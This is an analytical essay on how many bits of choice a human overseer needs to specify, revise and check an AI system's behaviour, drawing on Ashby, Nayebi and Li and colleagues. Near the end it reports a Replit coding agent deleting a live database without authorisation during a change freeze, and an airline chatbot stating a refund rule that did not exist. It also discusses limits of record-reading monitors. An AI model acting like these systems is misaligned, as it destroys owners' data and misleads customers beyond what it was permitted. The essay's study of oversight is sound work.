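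If there are M situations with 16 possible responses each, there are 16^M policies, and naming one takes 4M bits. One-sided adequacy reduces this only by a constant factor. Let *g*₀ be the share of responses that are good in each situation, and suppose the situations are independent, so that knowing a good response to one reveals nothing about the others. A policy is good only if all its responses are, so the share of good policies is *g*₀^M, and

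log₂(1/*g*) = M log₂(1/*g*₀)

This is roughly how many choice bits the overseer needs when the good responses are scattered at random.

| Share of responses that are good | 10 situations | 1,000 situations | 1,000,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 40 bits | 4,000 bits | 4,000,000 bits |
| half | 10 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 99% | 0.14 bits | 14.5 bits | 14,500 bits |

In the middle of this table, an overseer with 100 choice bits will almost certainly have no adequate policy to choose. With a thousand situations and half the responses good in each, the chance that at least one of the policies available to it is good in every situation is at most one in 2^900. The requisite-variety argument is right here, and it applies even if the overseer writes a criterion instead of intervening case by case.

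Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proves that when people and machines must agree on how well M objectives are met, the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to M in the worst case. The proof uses objectives that depend on private numbers. Each extra bit at best halves the receiver's uncertainty about the sender's number, and because the numbers for different objectives are unrelated, learning about one objective doesn't help with the next. Agreeing on a value is more demanding than finding something acceptable, which is all adequacy requires, but the growth with M is the same as in the table. Nayebi concludes that we should be selective about how many tasks we try to align machines on.

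In both cases, the problem can be avoided if the situations are not independent. Ashby's thermostat depended on this, since a given kind of disturbance always needed the same response. In one version in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, there are three kinds of disturbance. Choosing 400 responses separately would take 634 bits, but choosing a rule that lists one response for each kind takes 4.75 bits.

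Whether the overseer can write an adequate specification therefore depends on how many situations need separate decisions, which may be far fewer than the total number of situations. In the extreme case, one response is good everywhere. "Stop and ask a person" comes close to this for a machine that drafts contracts, because delay rarely does much harm there, but it would be a terrible rule for a machine that controls a ventilator.

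### How much is there to describe?

People who think about advanced AI disagree about how long a general description of what humans want would have to be. Optimists think it could be quite short if the machine's concepts resemble ours.

The main question in John Wentworth's research on *natural abstraction*, according to *The Plan − 2023 Version*, is which structures in an environment many kinds of adaptive systems will come to use as internal concepts. If people and machines arrive at roughly the same concepts, the overseer only has to point to concepts the machine already has.

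On the pessimistic view, a capable machine might use concepts that have little to do with human ones. A satisfactory description could then be about as large as a description of an entire human brain, and it might be easier for the machine to keep consulting people about its major decisions than for people to write the description.

Nayebi offers some support for optimism. Models learn largely from material that people produced, so their expectations may start out close to ours. But in the proofs, a shared starting point doesn't always make agreement feasible for agents with limited computing power.

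Neither view settles how much an overseer has to write, because an adequate criterion doesn't need to describe everything people want. A complete description would be adequate, so its length is an upper limit on what the overseer needs to write, but a small part of the good set may have a far shorter description. The council that could afford to visit every house didn't need to describe which ones had damaged drains. Similarly, a request to prove a particular theorem doesn't need a theory of human values if the machine's only possible output is a text for a proof checker.

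This shortcut is most promising for narrow tasks. A machine that acts across medicine, law and family life will meet many situations that need separate judgements, and a criterion for all its conduct has to be right in every one. The dispute about concepts matters most for such a machine, since a shared concept could be a single rule that covers many situations.

### Changing the criterion later

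So far we have assumed that the overseer writes a criterion once and can't change it. Chin and colleagues argue that being in control also requires being able to reset goals as circumstances and desires change. Someone whose job applications keep failing may send more of them, or may give up and retire early. A retailer may change its products, or close all its shops and sell only online. On this account, people can lose control by becoming unable to change their goals, even if the original goals were sensible.

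Revision lets an overseer use choice bits over time. Someone who picks one of 1,024 criteria every month has 10 choice bits a month and 120 a year. As with answers to a machine's questions, this total is only the sum of the separate choices, but the overseer can make each one after learning more about what is needed.

Deciding what to do as situations arise can take far fewer bits than writing a policy in advance. Suppose there are a million possible situations, and half the possible responses to each are good. A policy for all of them would take about a million choice bits. If only one situation arises each day and the machine can wait for an answer, the overseer needs to supply only about one bit a day, or 365 a year, because nobody has to decide what to do in situations that never happen.

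The law returns as a limit on speed, as it did for the reviewer who could give only 48 verdicts a day on 10,000 outcomes. *The CASE Framework* expresses the remedy as a gain, G, which must satisfy

human variety × G ≥ agents' variety

Here G has to be just over 208, so the reviewer could keep up if each ruling settled 209 outcomes. One ruling could fit that many only if the outcomes had enough in common.

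Revision also helps an overseer who can't tell in advance which entry is good but can recognise a bad result. If a tenth of the entries are good, trying them at random takes ten attempts on average, nine of them failures. That many failures may be tolerable when choosing wallpaper but not in surgery.

The same problem limits training by feedback. Companies often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and a plain choice between two gives at most one bit. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts human feedback at about 1 to 2 bits per comparison, and predicts that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the gap between the machine's capacity and the person's. At 2 bits each, a gap of a million bits would take half a million comparisons. The paper predicts only the form of the relationship, because nobody knows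 these capacities for real models.

### When revision comes too late

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, calculate how often someone should check a long task. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p*^L. To keep this above a target τ, checks can be at most

ln τ / ln *p*

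steps apart, rounded down. For 95% reliable steps and a target of 50%, that is 13 steps.

A task of 100 steps then needs eight checks. If each check repairs an error 99% of the time, the chance that at least one of them leaves an error is at most 3.8%. A single check at the end would fail at most about 1% of the time, because there is only one chance to miss something. But a final check cannot repair irreversible damage. Li and colleagues therefore want checks before irreversible actions, and cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database without authorisation during a freeze on changes.

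An overseer who revises a criterion also needs evidence that the current one is failing, and the machine's records may not contain it. Li and colleagues prove that if two runs leave identical records but only one has departed from the goal, no monitor that reads only the records can judge both correctly. Adding more monitors of the same records doesn't help. In their example, a reference to a scientific paper looks the same on the page whether or not the paper exists, so the reader has to search the literature to find out. An overseer who relies on the records has to treat the two cases alike, however many criteria are available.

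Li and colleagues hold that routine checks can be automatic, but that the people or institution responsible for the goal must authorise any revision of it. If the machine may revise its own goal, it can pursue more goals over time, but the overseer gains no choice bits. The institution may still have to answer for what its machine decides. When Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a refund rule that the airline didn't have, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument.
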